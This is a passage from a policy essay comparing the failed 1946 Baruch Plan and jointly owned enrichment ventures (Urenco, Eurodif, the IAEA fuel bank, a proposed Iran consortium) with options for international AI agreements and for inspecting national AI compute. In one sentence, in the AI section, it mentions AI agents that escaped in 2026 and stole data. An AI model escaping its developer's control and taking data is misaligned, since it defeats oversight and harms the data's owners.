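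If the United States had abandoned the plan partway through, it would have kept its bombs and plants and learned where Soviet uranium and facilities were. Wallace raised this objection with Truman in July 1946, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could leave the process after the early stages and lose little.

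The Soviet Union faced a real danger. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before it could build a bomb, and planners were held back partly because they did not know where to aim. An honest survey would have helped them find targets, and they would have kept that information. Delay added to the risk. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946 and fifty by 1948, so if even a two-year transition had broken down, the Soviet Union could have faced a much larger arsenal.

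Under the order of steps the Soviet Union proposed, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, without any agreed way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have become the only country with atomic bombs. The United States would have remained exposed until international control was working, which the Soviet Union could have delayed indefinitely by disagreeing about the details or using its veto.

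The United States would also have lost the weapon it relied on to offset the Soviet army. After demobilisation, the Soviet Union still had 175 divisions. The Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in Western Europe, not counting Britain.

American negotiators had good reason to refuse these terms, but the United States could have recovered from accepting them more easily than the Soviet Union could have recovered from accepting the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would have had to disclose secrets, which it could not have made secret again. Gromyko's convention dealt with weapons, so the United States would have kept its enrichment plants, its reactors and the people who knew how to run them. If it had noticed the need in time, it could have built new bombs faster than any other country could have built its first.

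Smaller steps might have reduced the risk to both sides if the two governments could have agreed on which steps were equal. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this is especially hard when the parties disagree about how strong each of them is. They also note that, on any timetable, inspection thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet programme would have revealed enough about the country to make an attack easier. The Soviet government would therefore have seen the inspection itself as a threat.

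American politics made the order hard to change anyway. According to a State Department record of the delegation's discussions, Baruch pointed out that two leading senators, Connally and Vandenberg, had been emphatic about proceeding by stages.

### Three reports and a Soviet test

The Soviet position on inspection shifted during the autumn of 1946. On 12 October, Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that their case looked weak because they seemed to oppose all inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes what followed, using cables from Stalin's files. On 29 October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But on 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council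 system. Stalin agreed two days later.

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* therefore goes slightly too far in claiming that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech. How much the shift mattered is harder to judge. Molotov gave a tactical reason for it in his cable, which was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out control. The new bodies would also have worked under a council in which the Soviet Union had a veto.

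Baruch wanted the Commission to take a position before the end of the year. On 5 December he submitted draft conclusions, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow (Gromyko, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The draft rejected a ban alone as inadequate, asked the great powers not to use the veto to protect violators, and provided for a transition in stages. The Commission would decide when each stage was complete. To the Soviet Union, this meant that a body with an American majority would judge when the United States had to disarm.

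On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted its first report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report.

The Soviet Union made a more detailed offer on 11 June 1947 (the date is from a US government chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents). An international commission would periodically inspect mines and atomic plants, and could investigate further if it suspected a violation. States would still own and run these facilities, and the ban on weapons would still come first. The offer was close to the arrangement that the American consultants had tried to design in 1946 and abandoned. The majority in the Commission also found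 it inadequate.

The International Atomic Energy Agency later built a working system on inspection of nationally owned plants, which makes the 1947 offer look better in hindsight. The offer may still not have worked in the Soviet Union under Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, whether for inspection or monitoring.

Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, follows the talks to their end. The second report, in September 1947, settled nothing, and in the third, in May 1948, the negotiators admitted that they had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed them to continue. At its session that autumn, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that a ban on atomic weapons come before controls. It proposed two conventions, one on prohibition and one on control, which states would sign and bring into force at the same time. The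 Western majority rejected this. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a Soviet directive from November 1948, which told the delegation that the proposed national quotas for atomic production were useless unless states prohibited atomic weapons.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks were over by November. Both sides now had a weapon to give up, which made an exchange easier to imagine. By January 1952, each country had an arsenal and a military that planned to use it. That month, according to ICAAD's chronology, the Soviet delegation was still proposing that the ban and international control take effect simultaneously.

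### Why the talks failed

Baruch's terms are the easiest explanation to document. In its first detailed attack on the plan, the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could continue making bombs through most of the transition. Wallace raised the same objection from inside the American government. Baruch and his advisers did not try very hard to address it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians conclude that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a less favourable one, because the United States would still be far ahead without an agreement.

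Fairer terms might also have failed. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Wilson Center's account of the cables partly supports him. Stalin and Molotov took great care over the Soviet position, but the account does not conclude that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative was useful for that.

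This evidence also has limits. Gromyko was recalling events decades later, and he had helped conduct the policy he was explaining. A government that hoped for an agreement but did not want to depend on one would also start a crash programme. The United States kept making bombs while it negotiated, and few people take that alone as proof that it was insincere. Still, Stalin's programme, his hostility to foreign inspectors and his apparent lack of fear of an arms race all suggest that he did not want an agreement.

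American leaders were also reluctant to give up their lead, which many thought would last. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of world output. The American government would soon propose to place uranium under international ownership. Others valued the bomb as a defence for Europe or as a source of diplomatic pressure. Truman had lost interest in a deal by mid-1946, when he concluded that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy.

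Espionage and secrecy probably hardened these attitudes more than they created them. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 greatly reduced American support for international control, and Soviet agents had obtained information from the bomb project. But historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union, and the quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran would have damaged trust even without it.

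Secrecy also made American officials overestimate their advantage. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. People who believe they have a large arsenal and a twenty-year lead will demand major concessions for giving them up. If the officials had known that the lead would last only another three years, they might have settled for less, although some might instead have argued for attacking sooner.

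Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several obstacles were each large enough to prevent an agreement. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have changed the result. A different result would have required something like Stalin's early death, a Soviet Union content with second place, or two equally strong powers. This seems right about the plan as a whole. It is less certain that a smaller agreement was impossible, because the Americans never explored how much inspection Stalin would have accepted, and in 1948 the Western majority rejected the Soviet offer to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time.

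### What the episode suggests for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea got as far as it did, and they do not treat its failure as proof that radical proposals are a waste of time. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence, and less than a year after first using it, officially offered to hand the technology to an international body. They think such an offer can happen when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people already feel that ordinary politics has failed.

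One warning from this history is that official support for international control can be "tenuous and cynical". James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in his department and away from Congress. Some officials liked negotiations because the public wanted them and because the Soviet Union would take the blame if they failed. Baruch gave up hope of an agreement soon after the talks stalled, and even a sincere supporter like Oppenheimer, the plan's leading scientific author, urged the American delegation to withdraw in 1947. A government that endorses a joint AI project today may have similar motives, so its endorsement says little about its commitment until it has to give something up.

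They also advise advocates to build a coalition of people who want the same policy for different reasons, because individuals change their minds. Byrnes's first attempt in late 1945 failed after he excluded sceptical members of Congress. Officials close to retirement may be unusually willing to back an ambitious scheme, since they have a legacy to gain and little to lose. Advocates should be particularly suspicious of secrecy, which allowed Groves to win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts, when his own estimate of the Soviet programme was badly wrong.

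It is debatable how far any of this applies to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that they are studying a single case, and that they know much more about the American side of it than the Soviet side. They also list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Private companies build most AI, the knowledge is widely spread, and the technology already has great economic value, so there is more to lose by restricting it. Outsiders may not be able to detect a training run as they can a nuclear test. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little by adding more, while nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

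The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what atomic bombs did to two cities. AI has caused no comparable harm. The escaped agents of 2026 stole some data and embarrassed their developer, but that is unlikely to persuade a government to give up control of a strategic industry.

Some of the differences favour an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other and are less completely opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union were. The sequencing problem may also be milder. In 1946 only the United States had the weapon, whereas the United States and China both have companies that build advanced AI, so they could open their data centres at the same time. But if one country is well ahead, it will be tempted to repeat Baruch's offer by asking the other to make its disclosures first and leaving its own model weights until last.

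*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone. That is true, but it leaves out the order of the plan's steps, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse even if it had cared nothing for sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency began to provide in 1957.

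The history gives this second claim only limited support. Inspection of national programmes was also proposed in 1947, and it failed along with the monopoly. The partial measures came after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested bombs, and they mainly restrained countries that had none. These measures are better evidence that great powers will agree to limit other countries than that they would accept inspection of their own most advanced work.

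## Jointly owned uranium enrichment: Urenco, Eurodif and the fuel bank

States have shared uranium enrichment since the 1970s, though never on the terms the American consultants wanted in 1946. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up one joint company, Urenco, and France and several partners set up another, Eurodif. The founders mainly wanted cheap, reliable reactor fuel, and neither company had a monopoly. The two companies are still the closest real examples of states jointly owning a hazardous stage. A fuel reserve in Kazakhstan and a proposed consortium with Iran are later attempts to supply countries with fuel without giving each of them a plant that could make bomb material.

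### Why one plant can make both fuel and bomb material

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7% in natural uranium to about 3.5% for most power reactors, or about 93% for a typical bomb. Modern plants do this with gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin a uranium gas at high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, and the gas near the centre, now richer in uranium-235, passes to another centrifuge. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade. To make bomb material, the operator can put reactor fuel through the same machines again or connect them differently.

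Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into the first few per cent. Of 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. An enrichment plant that loses none of these has to remove 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5%, another 165 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 93%. The actual effort follows a similar pattern. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by an independent group of experts, enriching uranium for ordinary reactor fuel takes six-tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, and enriching it to 20%, which some research reactors use, takes nine-tenths.

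The experts estimated that a large conference room could hold enough centrifuges to make material for one bomb, and that an existing plant might need only a few months to produce that material. A country with an enrichment plant can therefore have a short breakout time without having broken any rule.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

In the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, traces their partnership to a declaration of principles in November 1968. Each country could have made fuel for its own reactors, but not at a competitive price. They also had a political reason to work together, because many people were uneasy about an enrichment plant in West Germany. The first German-owned capacity was therefore in the Netherlands, in a plant that the Germans and Dutch owned jointly and an international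 team ran.

The three governments signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Its text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee, on which each government has one vote, supervises the companies. Every committee decision must be unanimous, so any of the three governments can veto the export of equipment, the transfer of information to outsiders, the site of a major plant or a change in the companies' ownership. Managers make the commercial decisions. The IAEA experts considered this separation of politics from business a good model, and said it had never disrupted the company's operations.

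The partners also gave up separate commercial work on centrifuges. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must offer it to the joint company, and may go ahead alone only if the company does not accept within four months. It must also offer the results to the company before using them.

This restriction does not cover military work. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty let it enrich uranium for them in its own plants, but not with information its partners had supplied for the joint project. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. All three governments also promised not to use the project to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them.

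The treaty also guards against denial of supply. The joint companies must try to fill any order for enrichment from a customer in the three countries, even if they have to build new capacity. If the other partners will not pay for the expansion, the customer's country can insist on it by covering the shortfall, so a partner with enough money has a right to fuel that the others cannot veto.

For about twenty years, Urenco was less of a joint enterprise than the treaty suggests. The partners had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They also abandoned equal investment, and at one stage the host country owned 90% of each plant. Through the late 1970s and 1980s Urenco was in effect three national companies, each able to design centrifuges, build them and run a plant. This lasted until a reorganisation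 in 1993 put plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. The British and Dutch governments now each own a third of the company. The energy companies E.ON and RWE indirectly share the German holding, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*.

Urenco's technology has since spread to plants in the United States and France. The three governments signed an agreement with the United States in July 1992, and a document in the archive of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch research centre, links that agreement to Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico. A later treaty let the French company Areva use the centrifuges and become joint owner of the business that develops them. Urenco describes both treaties as extending the conditions agreed at Almelo.

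The plants in both countries receive the centrifuges as "black boxes", which their staff run without learning how to make them. The American agreement provides for the transfer of some classified information, which the plant needed for its licence, construction and operation, but the black box still makes the machine much harder to copy. It offers less protection against misuse, because someone who controls a cascade can rearrange the pipes between the machines without knowing how to build a centrifuge.

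### A. Q. Khan's theft

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. This gave him access to Dutch centrifuge designs. In late 1974 he spent time at the Almelo plant, helping to translate German documents about a more advanced machine. His behaviour aroused suspicion, and in 1975 his employer moved him to less sensitive work. That December he went to Pakistan and did not come back. He had taken centrifuge designs and information about the companies that supplied the parts.

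Pakistan used the designs and the suppliers to build an enrichment plant at Kahuta, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then Khan and a network of middlemen were also selling centrifuge designs and equipment abroad. They supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea until the network was exposed and he confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Iran's basic centrifuge comes from one of the designs he took. In 1983 a Dutch court had sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

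Joint ownership probably made the theft more damaging. Khan could read German designs in a Dutch plant because the partners were sharing their work, so one badly supervised employee was able to take secrets from two countries. Joint ownership was not the main cause of the theft, however, because a purely Dutch programme would also have used contractors.

The treaty's safeguards were designed for dangers other than the copying of documents. The Joint Committee could veto an official transfer of technology, but this did not stop a man who had copied the designs. Nuclear inspectors would not have noticed either, because they account for uranium and none was missing. Like the weights of an AI model, and unlike enriched uranium, the designs could be stolen while the originals stayed in place.

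The IAEA experts wrote thirty years later that strong oversight of technology and staff in a structure like Urenco's can reduce the risk of proliferation. That seems right, but the oversight would have to include contractors and their employees. It would also have to work from the beginning, because Urenco could not recover the designs by improving its security after Khan left.

### Eurodif and the dispute with Iran

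France shared the output of an enrichment plant without sharing the technology. In 1973 it founded Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build one large plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its share in 1975. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and only France among the partners had the barrier technology. Each partner received enriched uranium in proportion to its investment in the plant. At full capacity the plant could have met more than a quarter of the world's demand in 2004.

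This arrangement gave an employee of a foreign partner much less to steal. France also had nuclear weapons already, so seizing the plant would not have made it a new nuclear power. The IAEA experts therefore thought Eurodif had more potential than Urenco as a model for preventing proliferation. They recommended Urenco's approach for partners that already have their own centrifuge technology, and Eurodif's for partners that mostly do not.

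Partners without access to the technology have to trust the host. When Eurodif needed to replace its diffusion plant with centrifuges, the other shareholders could take part in the broad decision but had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. The experts thought a partner with a large investment might find this unacceptable. They expected the model to appeal mainly to countries that want fuel and care little about management or advanced technology.

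The partners also had to pay for their share of the fuel whether or not they needed it. Italy had taken 23% of the output but built fewer reactors than planned and tried to renegotiate. As other partners reduced their role, the French share grew and Eurodif became less multinational.

Iran's case was more bitter. The Shah's government had lent France $1 billion towards the plant and was entitled to 10% of its output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned most of the nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. Eurodif demanded compensation for the broken contracts. The dispute lasted until 1991, when a final settlement brought France's repayments to about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept an indirect shareholding but has never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

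The IAEA experts treat Iran as a customer whose plans had changed, much like Italy, and note that Iran got back most of its investment. Iranian officials have cited the affair as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. Both accounts are partly true. Iran broke off the arrangement first, when it had no use for the fuel. But once the two governments had fallen out, its shareholding gave it no practical way to get uranium from a plant in France.

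### The IAEA study of 2005

By 2004 interest in shared plants had revived. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Khan's network had shown how easily centrifuge technology could spread. That June Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, asked a group of experts to examine joint approaches to the nuclear industry. According to the IAEA, the group's members came from 26 countries and met over seven months.

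The experts compared each arrangement with a national plant under existing inspection, considering how much it would hinder the spread of weapons and how reliably it would provide fuel. They examined five options for enrichment.

| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers guarantee enrichment to countries that agree not to build their own plants | Spreads no know-how and uses an existing market | Someone must pay for spare capacity, and customers may doubt a private company's promise |
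| A group of governments guarantees supply | More reassuring than a company's promise | Hard to negotiate, and supplier states could still withhold consent |
| The IAEA guarantees supply, perhaps through a fuel bank | Broad membership and an established reputation | The agency's 35-member board would have to approve the guarantee |
| Owners convert a national plant to international ownership | Requires no new construction and could extend inspection to more plants | Raises questions of property rights and could spread know-how |
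| Several states build a new joint plant | Foreign managers and staff make diversion and seizure harder | Could spread know-how, and might not be able to compete |

The commercial case for another joint plant was weak because most customers could already get what they needed without helping to finance one. Existing plants could do about 50 million units of enrichment work a year, while customers needed about 38 million. One power station in Finland had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years.

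Many governments were also unwilling to give up their legal rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty protects its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment, as long as they keep their promise not to acquire weapons. The experts concluded that a rule confining enrichment to joint plants would change the treaty's basic bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to every state and the nuclear powers took further steps towards disarmament. Such a rule was unlikely to come soon, so the experts recommended voluntary arrangements. These avoid the legal problem, but a government that wants the option of building a bomb has little reason to join one.

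Earlier efforts had run into similar trouble. Several international studies between 1975 and 1987 considered shared plants or shared storage, mostly for plutonium, and generally found the proposals technically feasible. According to the IAEA report, these efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a country should have to promise to take part. A slowdown in reactor building then made the problem seem less urgent.

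The experts described inspection and export controls as the primary technical barriers to proliferation, and shared plants as a complement to them. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the debate of those years largely to the fear that more countries would acquire sensitive technology. Fuel guarantees were the easiest response to agree on, because they required no existing owner to share control of a plant. One modest exception was a centre that Russia and Kazakhstan founded at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2007. Armenia and Ukraine later bought stakes, but as with Eurodif, the foreign shareholders had no access to the technology.

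### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium in December 2010 as a last resort for countries that lost their fuel supply for political reasons. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation in the United States. Kazakhstan agreed in August 2015 to host the bank at a metal plant in Oskemen, and the storage building opened two years later. The uranium arrived in two shipments, in October and December 2019.

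The bank can hold up to 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to as much as 4.95%, enough to run one large power reactor for about three years. A country may buy from it if an exceptional event has interrupted its supply and it cannot obtain fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have an inspection agreement in force and be in good standing with the IAEA. The 2005 experts had expected such a guarantee to require customers to renounce enrichment. The bank does not require this, which made it easier for countries to accept but means it does less to discourage new enrichment plants.

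No country is known to have bought uranium from the bank. This may mean that the market works, or that having a reserve discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off. The bank has enough fuel to help one or two customers through a crisis, but not to protect many countries from a long embargo. Its uranium also has to leave Kazakhstan through Russia or China, and the IAEA needed transit agreements with both.

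The bank is only a partial case of joint operation, because an international body owns the fuel but others enrich it. However, the arrangement does limit what the host state could do with the fuel if it seized it. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so it could not easily turn the fuel into bomb material. The IAEA could choose a host without such a plant because storing fuel requires little more than a secure building. Hosting a jointly owned enrichment plant would give a country the ability to enrich uranium.

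### The proposed consortium with Iran

Joint enrichment came up again in 2025, in negotiations between Iran and the United States over Iran's nuclear programme. Accounts differ over whose idea it was. Linn (2025), in *Iran to US*, cites a *New York Times* report that Iran had proposed a joint venture with Arab states and American investment. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) attributes the idea to Oman. On 31 May the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written proposal that included a regional consortium monitored by the IAEA and the United States.

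Under terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Iran would build no new enrichment plants, stop developing new centrifuges and dismantle important equipment for processing uranium. In the meantime it could continue enriching above ground to 3%, according to Al Bawaba's *Secret U.S. nuclear proposal allows limited uranium enrichment in Iran*. The United States would help it obtain power reactors and negotiate the construction of the consortium's plants. Once Iran began to receive these benefits, it would have to stop enriching on its own soil, according to Fassihi, Sanger and Swan's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (2025). Ynet's *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran* mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as leading partners.

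The main disagreement was over where the plants would be. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) points out that a consortium might let both governments claim success, the United States by saying that Iran's government no longer controlled enrichment and Iran by saying that enrichment continued. But choosing a site would end this ambiguity. A senior Iranian official told Barak Ravid of Axios that a consortium outside Iran was "certainly doomed to fail".

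The United States reasonably feared that if the plant were in Iran, the government could expel the foreign staff and keep the machines. Iran had reason to fear that if the plant were in another country, that country could withhold the fuel, and its experience with Eurodif gave it little reason to trust a shareholding. Black-box centrifuges and a foreign workforce would have reduced the American concern, though they could not have stopped a seizure. A fuel reserve inside Iran might have reduced Iran's concern. But Iran also wanted the other side to recognise its right to enrich, which a fuel guarantee would not have provided.

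Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites that June, before the two sides had reached an agreement. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attacks, according to the IAEA estimate in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, by the agency's usual yardstick. A consortium would supply future fuel, so the parties would have needed a separate agreement about the existing stock.

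The idea came back in February 2026, when an Iranian official said that Iran would seriously consider joining a consortium and sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad in exchange for sanctions relief and recognition of its right to enrich (Mint, *Iran signals willingness to make nuclear concessions in exchange for sanctions relief*). i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* reported another plan, under which Iran would have suspended most nuclear activity for three to five years before joining. American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites permanently. Their formal position was zero enrichment, though an official told Axios that they would study a proposal for "small, token enrichment" if Iran could prove that it posed no threat (*Trump's Iran options*, 2026).

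The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. An interim accord in June called for 60 days of talks and for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision, according to ETV Bharat's *US Says Iran Agrees To Dilute Uranium Under Peace Deal* (2026). The truce soon collapsed. In late November Pakistan and Qatar were still carrying proposals between Iran and the United States, according to Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*, but the two governments had not agreed on a consortium. Iran had sent a new nuclear proposal through Qatar in early November but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock and not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *Risk of Renewed Conflict*. Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in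 The Business Times' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026) that none of the material would go abroad.

Since February, inspectors had checked only the Bushehr power station on site, according to a Western statement in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. They had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months. The day before that statement, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended. A consortium in Iran would need foreigners working in the plant every day, so it is hard to see how one could begin while Iran refuses occasional visits.

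### Host states, allies and inspectors

No host state has ever seized a Urenco or Eurodif plant, so the evidence about seizure comes from how these companies work. A Urenco country may leave the treaty with a year's notice. The IAEA experts thought a country that left could keep running the plant on its territory, but would find it difficult and expensive to make centrifuges for new capacity, because the necessary skills are now divided among three countries. This would discourage a government that wanted an independent enrichment industry, but would be less of an obstacle to one that wanted a few bombs quickly, since the existing machines could make the material within months. Foreign staff would at least make the seizure obvious, which is all the consultants of 1946 expected of them.

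Urenco's partners were military allies with close economic ties. They disagreed about designs, investment and marketing, but none of them had much reason to fear that another would use the plant against it. Most of Eurodif's partners were on similarly good terms. The one important exception was Iran, whose relations with France turned hostile and whose partnership ended in a decade of litigation. This matters for AI because the states that most need an agreement are rivals.

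Inspection continued under joint ownership, and the Treaty of Almelo requires it at Urenco. At Urenco's Dutch and German plants, inspectors from the IAEA and from Euratom, Europe's nuclear agency, can visit the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is enriching uranium beyond the declared level. Euratom also inspected the British plant until the end of 2020, when Britain left the agency and a national regulator took over. Euratom inspected Eurodif's plant too, although the IAEA's experts listed France among the countries with enrichment plants outside the IAEA's own system. Joint ownership probably made the inspectors' work easier by concentrating enrichment in fewer places and letting the partners see one another's work, but nobody has tried joint ownership without inspection. West Germany and the Netherlands had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were under American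 military protection, so we can't tell how much Urenco contributed to their decision not to build bombs.

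## Inspection of national AI programmes

Inspection of national AI programmes requires less of governments than joint operation. They do not have to choose a host state, merge rival companies or trust a common body with the weights, and a country that loses confidence in the agreement still has its own laboratories and staff. A joint laboratory would also need inspectors, as Urenco did, to check that no member was continuing the work separately. If inspection alone were enough, states would have little reason to take on the difficulties of shared ownership.

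### What inspectors would have to find out

To enforce a limit on frontier training, inspectors would need to know where a country's AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether the country has undeclared data centres.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over inspectors of AI programmes because uranium leaves traces. The uranium that enters an enrichment plant has to come out as product or waste, so inspectors can measure both and look for a shortfall. They also wipe surfaces inside a plant and analyse the dust, which can reveal years later that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

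Computation leaves no comparable physical trace. A chip that spent last month training a forbidden model looks the same as one that spent it answering customers' questions. The heat it gave off is gone, and the electricity bill does not show what the chip was doing. The finished model is a file that its owner can move or erase, and the computers' owner can edit their logs. Inspectors therefore have to watch while the chips are working, or obtain records that the developer could not have altered.

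According to Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), satellites and spies can show the broad shape of another country's activities, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute. Inspectors need the country's cooperation to find that out.

Revealing the evidence that proves a country's compliance may also make the country less secure. Emery‑Xu and colleagues give the example of cyber weapons, which get almost all their value from secrecy. Showing a cyber weapon to an inspector largely destroys that value, whereas counting the explosives in a depot doesn't make them less effective. Much of what an AI company knows is similar to a cyber weapon in this respect, since a training method that gives one company a lead stops doing so once its rivals have read it.

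### The main methods

A chip register would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip, from the factory onward. Because few companies make these chips, their production and sales records would give inspectors an independent total to compare with countries' declarations. A rival would learn from the register how much compute a country has and where it is, but nothing about how to train a model.

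The register would have gaps, because it would have to cover chips sold before it began, smuggled chips, and chips from Chinese factories, whose records foreigners would need to check for themselves. Missing even 1% of 10 million chips would leave 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for a very large training run.

Once inspectors have located a data centre, they need to find out whether it is training models or serving them to users. Traffic between chips is one clue, because conventional training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group can serve a finished model. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips, or require slow connections between the groups, without seeing the model itself. A centre with slow connections could still serve users but would be poorly suited to a frontier training run.

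This distinction may not last. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so they want checks that also work for small data centres. Reinforcement learning is already a problem, because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

Developers could also keep records of their training runs for inspectors to check later. During a run, the developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and immediately give the inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Altering a copy later would change its fingerprint. The inspectors could then pick part of the run at random, repeat the computation from one saved copy and see whether they arrived at the next.

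Such a check can show that a declared run matched the developer's description. Proving that the developer did no other runs is harder, because inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. The check also requires the weights and the training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues would therefore do the check in a shared neutral data centre, like those the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests, so that inspectors would learn only whether the developer had passed.

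On-site inspectors need no new technology. Unlike sensors, they can look at the machines, question engineers and follow up on odd answers. But they may learn far more than the agreement was meant to reveal, and they keep that knowledge when they return home.

Employees of the inspected companies can report things that inspectors miss, especially research that uses few chips. Their reports need not reveal much beyond the violation. People who report violations ordered by their own government would be hard to protect. They could put little trust in that government's promise of protection, so a serious system would probably have to offer to resettle informants abroad. Whistleblowing would also work better in a country where employees talk to journalists than in one where the security services watch them closely.

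The inspection methods that are ready now tend to reveal the most about the programme being inspected. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States would have to design special-purpose verification hardware, install it in data centres and build a shared data centre. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also find in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. They suggest combining human oversight with technical proofs and verification infrastructure.

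Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources already verifiable, because the members of a common institution can normally see what it does with their contributions. This only partly favours joint operation. Members of a joint laboratory could see what happened inside it, but they would still need the same chip registers and searches as everyone else to learn whether another member had a secret programme at home.

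### MIRI's draft agreement

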